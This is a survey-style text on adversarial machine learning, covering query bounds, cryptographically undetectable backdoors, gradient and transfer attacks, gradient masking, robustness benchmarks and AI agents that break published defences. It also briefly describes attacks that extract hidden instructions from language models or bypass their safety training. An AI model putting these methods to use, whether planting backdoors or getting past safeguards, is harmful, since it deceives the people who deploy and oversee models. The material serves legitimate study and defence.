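The counting argument treats every answer as one bit, but a list of scores can reveal more than one bit, and a noisy label can reveal less. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) relates the number of queries to the information in each answer.

Suppose the attacker wants to identify a secret with K equally likely values, such as which of K places the boundary runs through. At the start they are missing log₂K bits. If each answer reveals at most I bits about the secret, N answers reveal at most N × I. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the bits still missing into a minimum probability of error:

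error ≥ 1 − (N × I + 1)/log₂K.

To keep the error down to ε, the attacker therefore needs

N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂K − 1)/I.

If K is large enough for the numerator to be at least log₂(1/ε), this gives the simpler bound

N ≥ log₂(1/ε)/I.

For an error of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64, and the simpler bound holds for secrets with at least 211 possible values. The attacker needs at least 7 queries if each answer reveals 1 bit, and at least 67 if it reveals 0.1 bit. The longer formula is stricter for larger secrets. With about a million possible values (K = 2²⁰), it gives a minimum of 19 queries at 1 bit per answer and 188 at 0.1 bit.

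In both versions, an attacker who gets a tenth as much information per answer needs about ten times as many queries. The dependence on the error rate is less reliable. For the million-value secret at 1 bit per answer, lowering the error from 1% to 0.01% leaves the longer bound at 19 queries, because exact answers can identify the secret with certainty. The factor log(1/ε) becomes important when answers are noisy and the attacker has to keep querying to become more certain. Kaneko and Baldwin also state the simpler bound for secrets with only two values, but it fails in that case. One exact yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and identifies the secret without error, while the formula gives a minimum of seven queries.

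In the two-feature example, each label in the binary search gave the attacker one bit of information. A label from a thousand classes can give up to 10 bits, and a list of precise scores can give far more. Hiding the scores therefore slows an attack, but if the labels still reveal something about the secret, only a limit on queries can stop the attacker from learning it.

An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier needs to find out which attack works. If the same attack works on nearly every classifier that training could have produced, the attacker has almost nothing to learn, and the bound falls to zero.

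Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven language models, using attacks meant to extract hidden instructions, bypass safety training or recover deleted text. When the attacks adapted to earlier responses, the number of queries fell roughly in inverse proportion to the estimated information per response. Attacks that did not adapt showed no such pattern. The researchers estimated information about a yes-or-no matter, whether an attack had succeeded, so the proof does not explain the pattern. The pattern is still useful evidence that showing users more, such as the probabilities of words or the model's reasoning, reduces the number of queries an attack needs.

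### Adversarial examples that require a key

So far the attacker has had unlimited computing power but too little information. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can also have enough information but too little computing power. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

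The company can build this backdoor with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The company adds a signature checker to the finished classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, made up of unimportant digits, as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the label flips. The company can sign any input, but anyone else would have to forge a signature.

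Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing other altered inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The proof relies on the existence of one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), as does most of cryptography. The backdoor is undetectable only to people with black-box access. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the checker, but they still can't use the backdoor because they can't forge a signature.

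Goldwasser and colleagues use random Fourier features to hide a backdoor from someone with white-box access. This method feeds randomly weighted sums of the inputs through a cosine and trains only the final layer. The company training the network draws the supposedly random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the backdoor's key, a fixed vector, to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the label. Someone with all the weights and the training data could tell the altered network from an honestly trained one only by solving lattice problems, such as finding very short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, that the proof assumes to be hard. However, because the same key works for every input, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves.

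Both guarantees cover only the adversarial examples that the backdoor adds. If the original classifier had ordinary adversarial examples, anyone can still find them. If it had none, the signature construction gives every input an adversarial example, but an evaluator with full access to the weights could run every efficient attack and still report perfect accuracy.

Cryptography can help the defender in a similar way. Goldwasser and colleagues point to earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who constructed learning tasks in which genuine inputs carry signatures and the classifier checks them. Adversarial examples still exist for these classifiers, but no efficient attacker can find them. Ordinary photographs and emails have no such signatures, so the result shows what is possible in principle, not how to protect an existing classifier.

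A bank that cannot detect a backdoor in its classifier may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging the classifier's outputs over random noise added to each input removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But a company that knows how much noise the bank will add can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Adding more noise also makes the classifier less accurate.

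*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody could detect their white-box backdoor, but not that the key gave its owner any special power. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The construction therefore shows that full access to a model may not reveal tampering, but not that full access is insufficient for an attack.

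Bogdanov and colleagues close this gap for a different kind of backdoor. Their networks begin with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses n input numbers into m. The trainer secretly chooses the weights so that adding a pattern of +1s and −1s, the key, to any input barely changes the output. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm without the key can find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

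The tampering is also harder to detect than before. Even an observer who knows every weight and has unlimited computing power can tell a tampered network from an untampered one with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is about 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test on the size of the weights comes close to this limit.

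But this key produces collisions rather than flipped labels. Collisions are pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, and they could cause false matches in a system that compares images. The proof also requires the later layers to roughly preserve distances, which rules out an ordinary classifier that ends in a small layer with one output for each of ten classes. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. The network's first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57, so the proof offers little assurance that the tampering would go unnoticed at that size.

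In a separate test on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, the key reduced the output difference to about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other algorithms reduced it to 0.03. The proof that nobody can detect the tampering doesn't cover a key that strong, although the researchers think detection may still take an impractical amount of computing.

### Attacks without queries

Some attackers never query the target. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) study when such an attacker can defeat every possible defender. They measure computing power by circuit size, the number of logic gates in a circuit. They prove that if a circuit of size S can learn a task with error rate ε, the task allows at least one of the following:

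- **A watermark.** The owner, with a circuit of size S, trains a classifier and prepares ordinary-looking test inputs. Anyone who takes the classifier and has much less computing power, below about √S, gets more than 2ε of the test inputs wrong. Someone who trains a new classifier with a circuit of size S can do better, so the test exposes only those who took the owner's.
- **An adversarial defence.** The defender, with a circuit of size proportional to S, trains a classifier and hands it to an attacker whose circuit is smaller than about √S. Whatever batch of inputs the attacker sends back, the classifier gets at most 7ε of them wrong or the defender flags the batch as an attack. The defender must not flag ordinary batches.
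- **A transferable attack.** The attacker, with a circuit of size S, produces ordinary-looking inputs without seeing or querying the target. Every defender with a circuit of size S gets more than 2ε of them wrong.

A transferable attack in this sense need not be a small change to a given input. It only has to be hard to distinguish from ordinary data. (The formal theorem also guarantees one of the three only for some proportion of input sizes, and not for every large one.)

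The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner who prepares test inputs and an opponent who tries to answer them correctly or spot them. If the opponent has a good enough strategy, a defender can use it to flag a batch of inputs whenever the strategy flags the batch or gives answers that differ too often from the classifier's. If the owner wins, the test is a watermark provided that someone with more computing power could have answered it by training from scratch. Otherwise the test fools everyone, which makes it a transferable attack.

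Głuch and colleagues show that transferable attacks exist by constructing a task that has one. Points lie on a circle, and a line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half the examples are unencrypted, and half are encrypted with a scheme that allows computation on encrypted data. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it, encrypts the point and sends it to the defender, who cannot tell that it is close to the line.

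In the proof sketch, an attacker who has learned the line to within ε = 1% can defeat a defender that has about a hundred times as much computing power. The defender's error rate is about 10ε², or 0.1%, on ordinary inputs. It rises to about 5% on the attacker's inputs, half of which are encrypted borderline points. The defender cannot filter out the attacker's inputs, but most of them fail to cause an error. The task is also unusual because an encrypted input has many correct answers, so the main theorem does not cover it.

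Attacks like this one cannot exist for simple tasks. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack contains two kinds of data that are very different but that no efficient algorithm can tell apart, which is a basic ingredient of cryptography. They also prove that a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, when the correct labels come from a class of limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way, which is three for lines in the plane.

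Linear spam filters also belong to such a class, yet Lowd and Meek's spammer got past them. The two results are consistent because those filters had to label every message as it came, whereas the defender here may refuse a batch that looks unusual. The attacker's task is also much harder here, since the same inputs must fool every defender with enough computing power. An attacker who only wants to fool one classifier, trained in the usual way and unable to refuse inputs, may succeed without any queries even on a task where a perfect defence exists.

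## Experiments with full knowledge of the model

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to change each weight. An attacker who has the weights can do nearly the same calculation, holding the weights fixed and computing how the loss would change with each number in the input. Changing those numbers to raise the loss for the correct class tends to move the input towards the decision boundary.

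### From weights to an attack

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It takes a single step. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient, and raises or lowers each pixel value by the full L-infinity budget in the direction that increases the loss. In the two-feature classifier, where s = 2x1 + x2 − 4, the score rises with both features, so an attacker with a budget of 1.1 lowers both features of the input (3, 1) by that amount. At the new point, (1.9, −0.1), the score has fallen from 3 to −0.3, which changes the label.

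An attacker who follows the gradient can use a smaller perturbation than one who guesses a direction. A perturbation in a guessed direction must be larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of values in the input. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the factor is about 55.

A single step works well only if the slope stays roughly the same across the whole budget. Suppose that changing one feature by *a* gives a margin of 0.5 − 4*a* + 4*a*², and that the budget is 1. The slope at *a* = 0 is negative, so increasing *a* initially lowers the margin, but the full step to *a* = 1 returns it to 0.5 and the attack fails. A step of 0.25 would have succeeded, with a margin of −0.25.

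Training a network on single-step adversarial examples can produce this kind of curve. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reports that the networks labelled 84.89% of ordinary images correctly, but none under a stronger set of attacks with a budget of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

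Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α × sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

Here x_t is the input after t steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and α is the step size. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attacker increases the loss. The projection Π moves any pixel value that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit, and keeps every value within the valid range. With a budget of 8/255, a common step size is 2/255. A pixel can then reach the limit in four steps, and the attacker uses the remaining steps, often dozens, to correct the direction as the gradient changes.

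PGD uses very little of what the attacker knows. Over 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, it uses 307,200 gradient signs, or about 38 kilobytes. WideResNet-28-10, a common test network for these images, has about 36.5 million weights, which take up roughly 146 megabytes. The attacker normally needs all the weights to compute the gradients, but a service that returned gradients and hid the weights would be just as easy to attack. PGD also doesn't use the training data, or any part of the decision boundary that isn't near the path it follows.

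Gradient attacks on trained classifiers are older than either of these methods. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, compared an attacker who had perfect knowledge of the classifier with one who had limited knowledge. The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier but had to train a surrogate on a dataset a fifth the size of the original. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, both attackers were highly successful against support vector machines, sometimes with only five changes.

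Even an attacker with perfect knowledge of the neural networks did poorly by following the gradient alone, but succeeded after adding a term that steered the input away from regions with little data. Against the support vector machines, not knowing the weights had made little difference.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Some defences make the gradient useless but leave the boundary roughly where it was, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the defender of the two-feature classifier rounds both features to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The score then changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves. Yet (1.9, −0.1) still gets a negative label. An attacker who has read the code can get around the defence by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and restoring it when checking the label.

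*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can mask the gradient and an attack for each. If the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation. If it adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it runs the input through a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control, the attacker rewrites the problem in different variables.

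Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples.

After that, more researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences and whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. The inventors knew everything about their own defences but lacked a suitable attack, and Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They chose the defences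 to cover a variety of approaches, so the result does not give a failure rate for published defences in general.

Gradient masking still occurs in recent defences. One defence from 2024 combined a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in it, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

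Evaluators can check for masking by letting the attacker change an image without limit. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the image with any other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran this check on classifiers for marks on ballots. One white-box attack still left a network with 16% accuracy, so the attack had failed.

Another warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack, so this result means the gradients are misleading. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found this pattern in two earlier defences. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used the same check on classifiers that compare inputs with training examples, and on some neural networks. Its black-box attack estimated the gradient from the model's outputs, using 16 or 32 samples.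 The attack was weaker than PGD on every classifier but one, which showed gradient masking.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined five signs that researchers had come to treat as a sufficient test for gradient masking. They found that the signs do not cover every case, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network.

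### What a failed attack can prove

When PGD fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or PGD has missed one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on the share of images that are safe from every attack. This bound assumes the attack keeps to its budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their results because a bug had made the changes ten times larger than the defence allowed.

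Accuracy under one attack can be well above a classifier's true robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a model trained with one method had an accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. PGD therefore missed existing adversarial examples for about 9% of the images.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks that make up AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, and a third looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, which helps when gradients are masked. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of nearly all undefended models to below 10%, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025).

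A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. Suppose an evaluator proves that the two-feature score can't change by more than 3 per unit of L-infinity distance. At (3, 1) the score is 3, so no change smaller than 1 can flip the label, whatever the attacker knows. In this case, 1 is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For deep networks, evaluators can often prove only a looser limit. If the proven limit were 6 per unit, the certificate would cover only changes smaller than 0.5. An attack might have found a change of 1.1 that flips the label, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether a change between 0.5 and 1.1 could do so.

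Certificates also hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A backdoor that only a key holder can use may create adversarial examples that no efficient white-box attack can find. Because those examples exist, no valid certificate could cover the inputs the backdoor affects.

### Accuracy under attack today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's models with the best models trained without any defence. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in a hundred classes.

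| Dataset and budget | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarial training has clearly helped, but even in the first row, the attack changes the label of about a fifth of the images the model had classified correctly, using changes of about 3% of the brightness range. The remaining 75% is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may leave out stronger recent defences.

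Stronger attacks than AutoAttack already exist. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that look for the smallest successful change and measured their strength over a range of budgets. Under L-infinity, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences. A defence's rank also depended heavily on the budget. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, changing the budget moved 17 defences by at least five places. A model's accuracy at 8/255 may therefore be a poor guide to how it compares with others at 4/255 or 16/255.

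### Having the code and knowing how to use it

Many published defences have public papers and code, but turning these into a working attack takes skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents have that skill. It used 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The agent could read the code and had to alter 1,000 images, each by no more than a fixed amount. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its ordinary level.

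The agents worked in four stages: run the defended model on an image, make the computation differentiable to get usable gradients, try a single sign step, and extend this to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the paper, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most of its failures came before it had a useful gradient. Some defences altered images with complicated code that the agent couldn't convert, and others contained steps with no obvious differentiable version.

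Giving the agents the paper that described the defence did not improve their results and sometimes made them worse. Even when Carlini and colleagues supplied a paper describing a successful attack on the defence, the success rate did not rise significantly. Although the agents had full white-box access, none broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, largely because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

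Scores rose within months. In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on the exercises, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the real defences. The exercises' clean code apparently made the two models look much closer in skill than they are.

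These agents are now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. An agent can read a defence's code and do some of the tuning that an adaptive attack needs. The fixed attack programs of 2020 could not, so it was fair for Tramèr and colleagues to argue that year that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. More recently, agents in *Claudini* devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed the existing ones.

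## Experiments with surrogates and no view of the target's internals

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights can run a gradient attack on a surrogate model and submit the result to the target. The surrogate may be a public model for the same task or one the attacker trains. The attacker need not query the target beforehand, although some attackers use queries to train the surrogate.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

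Training an image classifier usually takes thousands of labelled examples, which an attacker may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target instead. Their first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, whose service trained classifiers automatically on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and 36 hours later had a network with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its architecture or weights, and each query returned a single label.

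The attacker started with 100 or 150 images of digits and queried the target for their labels. Images of random noise did not help, because surrogates trained on them failed to learn. The attacker trained a first, poor surrogate on the few real images and used its gradients to make more images. For each image, they computed how the surrogate's score for the target's label changed with each pixel, then shifted every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range, up or down depending on the sign of that slope. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels are especially useful for locating the boundary. The attacker queried the target for these labels, added the images to the set and retrained the surrogate. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400, each of which took one query.

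The resulting surrogates were mediocre classifiers, but the attacker evidently does not need a faithful copy of the target. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images and labelled 81.20% of digits correctly. The other started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and labelled 67.00% correctly. When Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to each surrogate, MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first and 78.72% of those from the second. In a separate test on traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least about as well as those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

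Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. With 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate (a simple linear model), they fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. With 2,000 queries and a more efficient way of choosing the images, the success rate against Google's rose to 97.72%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which may be why a linear surrogate worked so well against it.

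The attacker has to make the queries only once. The 800 queries were enough to produce 10,000 adversarial examples, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed thousands of queries to disguise one message.

These success rates need some qualification. The attacker could change every pixel by 30% of the brightness range, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A person can still read a digit after that change, but a photograph would look obviously altered. The rates also include the 5% to 8% of digits that the targets got wrong anyway. The companies only hosted the classifiers, which were trained on an easy public dataset, so the results are weak evidence about the companies' own products. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), generalized the method to any kind of classifier.

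### Why errors carry over

Adversarial examples may transfer because models trained for the same task learn the same features, including some that people do not notice. Co and colleagues suggest that their noise patterns transfer because the target networks have the same training set and similar learning algorithms and components. Głuch and colleagues describe a stronger conjecture, made by Tramèr and others in 2017, that if two models are both accurate and both easy to fool, adversarial examples for one will fool the other. Tramèr and his co-authors showed that this does not hold in general.

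Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, replaced the idea of similarity with quantities that can be measured. Close to an input, the target's loss rises or falls at a roughly constant slope. If the attacker moves the input an L2 distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ.

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would achieve ε × ‖g‖. Using a surrogate multiplies this by cos θ, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

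In the two-feature example, the target's score is 2x1 + x2 − 4. Suppose the attacker's surrogate gives both features the same weight. The attacker then lowers both by the same amount and moves from (3, 1) to (2, 0), which is on the target's boundary. This move has length 1.41, only 5% more than the 1.34 of the shortest move that reaches the boundary, even though the surrogate's ratio of weights is wrong by a factor of two.

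With more features, even a badly aligned surrogate can be useful. If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is 0.1, the two gradients are 84 degrees apart. Where the boundary is flat, following the surrogate's gradient requires a change ten times the shortest, which a large enough budget allows. A random direction in the image with 150,528 numbers requires a change about 388 times the shortest.

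Demontis and colleagues measured the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient (cos θ), and how much the surrogate's loss at an input varies when the surrogate is trained on a different sample of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may be exploiting a quirk of one surrogate that no other model shares.

Their main experiment used images of the digits 8 and 9 and six learning algorithms, each in a simple and a complex version. The targets were trained on 5,900 images and the surrogates on up to 5,900 others, and the attacker made no queries. The better the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to matching a white-box attack. Complex targets had larger gradients than simple targets of the same type and were easier to fool. Simple surrogates, whose loss varied less, transferred better on average. They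 did almost as well when trained on 1,180 images, a fifth of the full set. A second experiment, in which the attacker could add up to 30 features to an Android malware sample, confirmed the main findings.

The attacker cannot measure alignment without access to the target, so these results can help in choosing a surrogate but not in predicting whether a particular attack will work. Preferring simple surrogates also has a drawback, because examples made on them need larger changes. Demontis and colleagues recommend making the largest allowed change instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate's label flips, because the target's boundary may be further away.

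An attack can also fit a single surrogate too closely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to make adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs, then tested them on other models. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, four times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images that each model mislabelled.

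| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 | 49.7 | 41.3 |

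Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on every other model. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, raised success above the one-step rate on most of those models. GRA, a more elaborate gradient method, raised success on Inception-v3 from 18% to 82% with the same surrogate and budget. Part of the failure that seems to come from not knowing the target therefore comes from using the surrogate poorly.

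### What has to match

The surrogate normally has to perform the same task as the target, which is usually easy to arrange. For example, Papernot and colleagues' attacker knew only that the target classified digits, and could draw some digits.

Papernot and colleagues tried nine architectures for the surrogate and concluded that the choice had a limited effect. That understates the effect, since success ranged from 43% to 76% in one comparison. The biggest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image.

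The table above appears to show a sharper divide, with transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks like the surrogate. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. But Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found no such simple rule in *BlackboxBench*, which tested all 144 pairings of twelve networks, three from each of two convolutional and two transformer families. Examples transferred well within every family, but results varied between families. ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, had high transfer with Swin despite their different designs.

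Zheng and colleagues found that the similarity between the perturbations that succeed against each model was a better predictor. But this similarity is nearly the same thing as the result it predicts, and an attacker would need to query the target to measure it.

A mismatch in preprocessing can erase the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. DiffPure, in the last column of the table, is a purifier, which cleans each image before classifying it, and it held GRA to 41.3%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that a perturbation may rely on pixels that the target's purifier smooths out, and advises attackers to avoid surrogates that are sensitive to too many pixels.

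These experiments test the effect of training data less than that of any other factor. Zheng and colleagues held the data and the training objective fixed to isolate the effect of architecture, so every surrogate had learned the same thousand classes from the same photographs as its target. Someone attacking a commercial service may not know its list of classes, let alone have its training images. Demontis and colleagues used separate images, but drew them from the same dataset. Papernot and colleagues came closest to a real mismatch by using digits drawn on a trackpad, which lowered success only from 84% to 79%. But digits are an easy case, and the attacker still had the target's labels.

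A surrogate can even be one of the targets. The best combination of attacks in *BlackboxBench* had an average success rate of 78.5% over 17 targets, but those targets included the five surrogates used to build the examples. If it fooled those five every time, its average on the other twelve was about 70%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also describes the usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, as prone to overestimating transfer, and adds stricter tests. It counts only images that all the surrogates and targets classify correctly before the attack, so existing errors don't inflate the success rate.

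### Adversarially trained models

The table's success rates for the adversarially trained model are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled image as a success, including the model's ordinary errors. The weakest attack has a success rate of 39.7%, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *BlackboxBench* mislabels 36% of unaltered photographs. If the two models have similar error rates, GRA fooled the model in the table on only about 14% of the images, and the other attacks hardly fooled it at all.

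Papernot and colleagues found earlier that the protection depends on the size of the changes used in training. They trained a digit classifier on changes of 0.15, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and attacked it with changes of 0.3. A single-step attack using the classifier's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time, while one using a surrogate's gradients succeeded 39% of the time, a sign of gradient masking. When they trained on changes of 0.3, the surrogate attack's success rate fell to 1.3%. A stronger attack might have done better, since networks trained on single-step examples can fail completely against PGD.

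The attacker can also use an adversarially trained surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with standard versions. The transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with and without adversarial training, and a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 adversarial images, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

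| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Against adversarially trained targets, switching to a surrogate with the same kind of training cut the targets' accuracy from 48% to 13%. An attacker therefore benefits greatly from knowing about the defence and being able to download or train a model that uses it. Comparisons within each column are fair because the targets are the same, but comparing the columns is riskier because adversarial training also changes a model's accuracy on unaltered images.

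Zheng and colleagues agree that examples transfer best between models with the same kind of training. They found that standard and adversarially trained models respond to different spatial frequencies, roughly the coarse and fine detail in an image, and that perturbations reflect these differences. But they report that transfer between the two kinds of model is generally very low. Awad and colleagues, in contrast, found that adversarially trained surrogates work better than standard ones even against standard targets. Zheng and colleagues used about half the budget and different attacks, either of which might explain the disagreement.

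Making a defended surrogate more robust does not seem to help further. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and found no consistent relationship between a surrogate's rank and how well its examples transferred. This is compatible with Awad and colleagues' result because they compared models with and without adversarial training, not defended models of differing robustness.

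### Choosing the wrong label

Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. Zheng and colleagues gave targeted attackers twice the budget, more steps and a better-suited loss function, but most methods still failed to make other models return the chosen label. Methods that first fine-tune the surrogate considerably narrowed the gap with untargeted attacks.

A targeted attacker also needs the surrogate and the target to agree about what lies beyond the region of the correct class, which doesn't matter in an untargeted attack. As Papernot and colleagues enlarged their changes, MetaMind's network came to label most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, whatever the originals were. At one setting, it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s, which would help a targeted attacker only if the label they wanted was 8.

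### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on many different inputs. Earlier methods computed such patterns from a model's weights, for example by running DeepFool repeatedly over a set of images. Co and colleagues instead used Perlin noise, a standard way of generating natural-looking textures for films. They varied only four settings and needed neither weights nor a surrogate.

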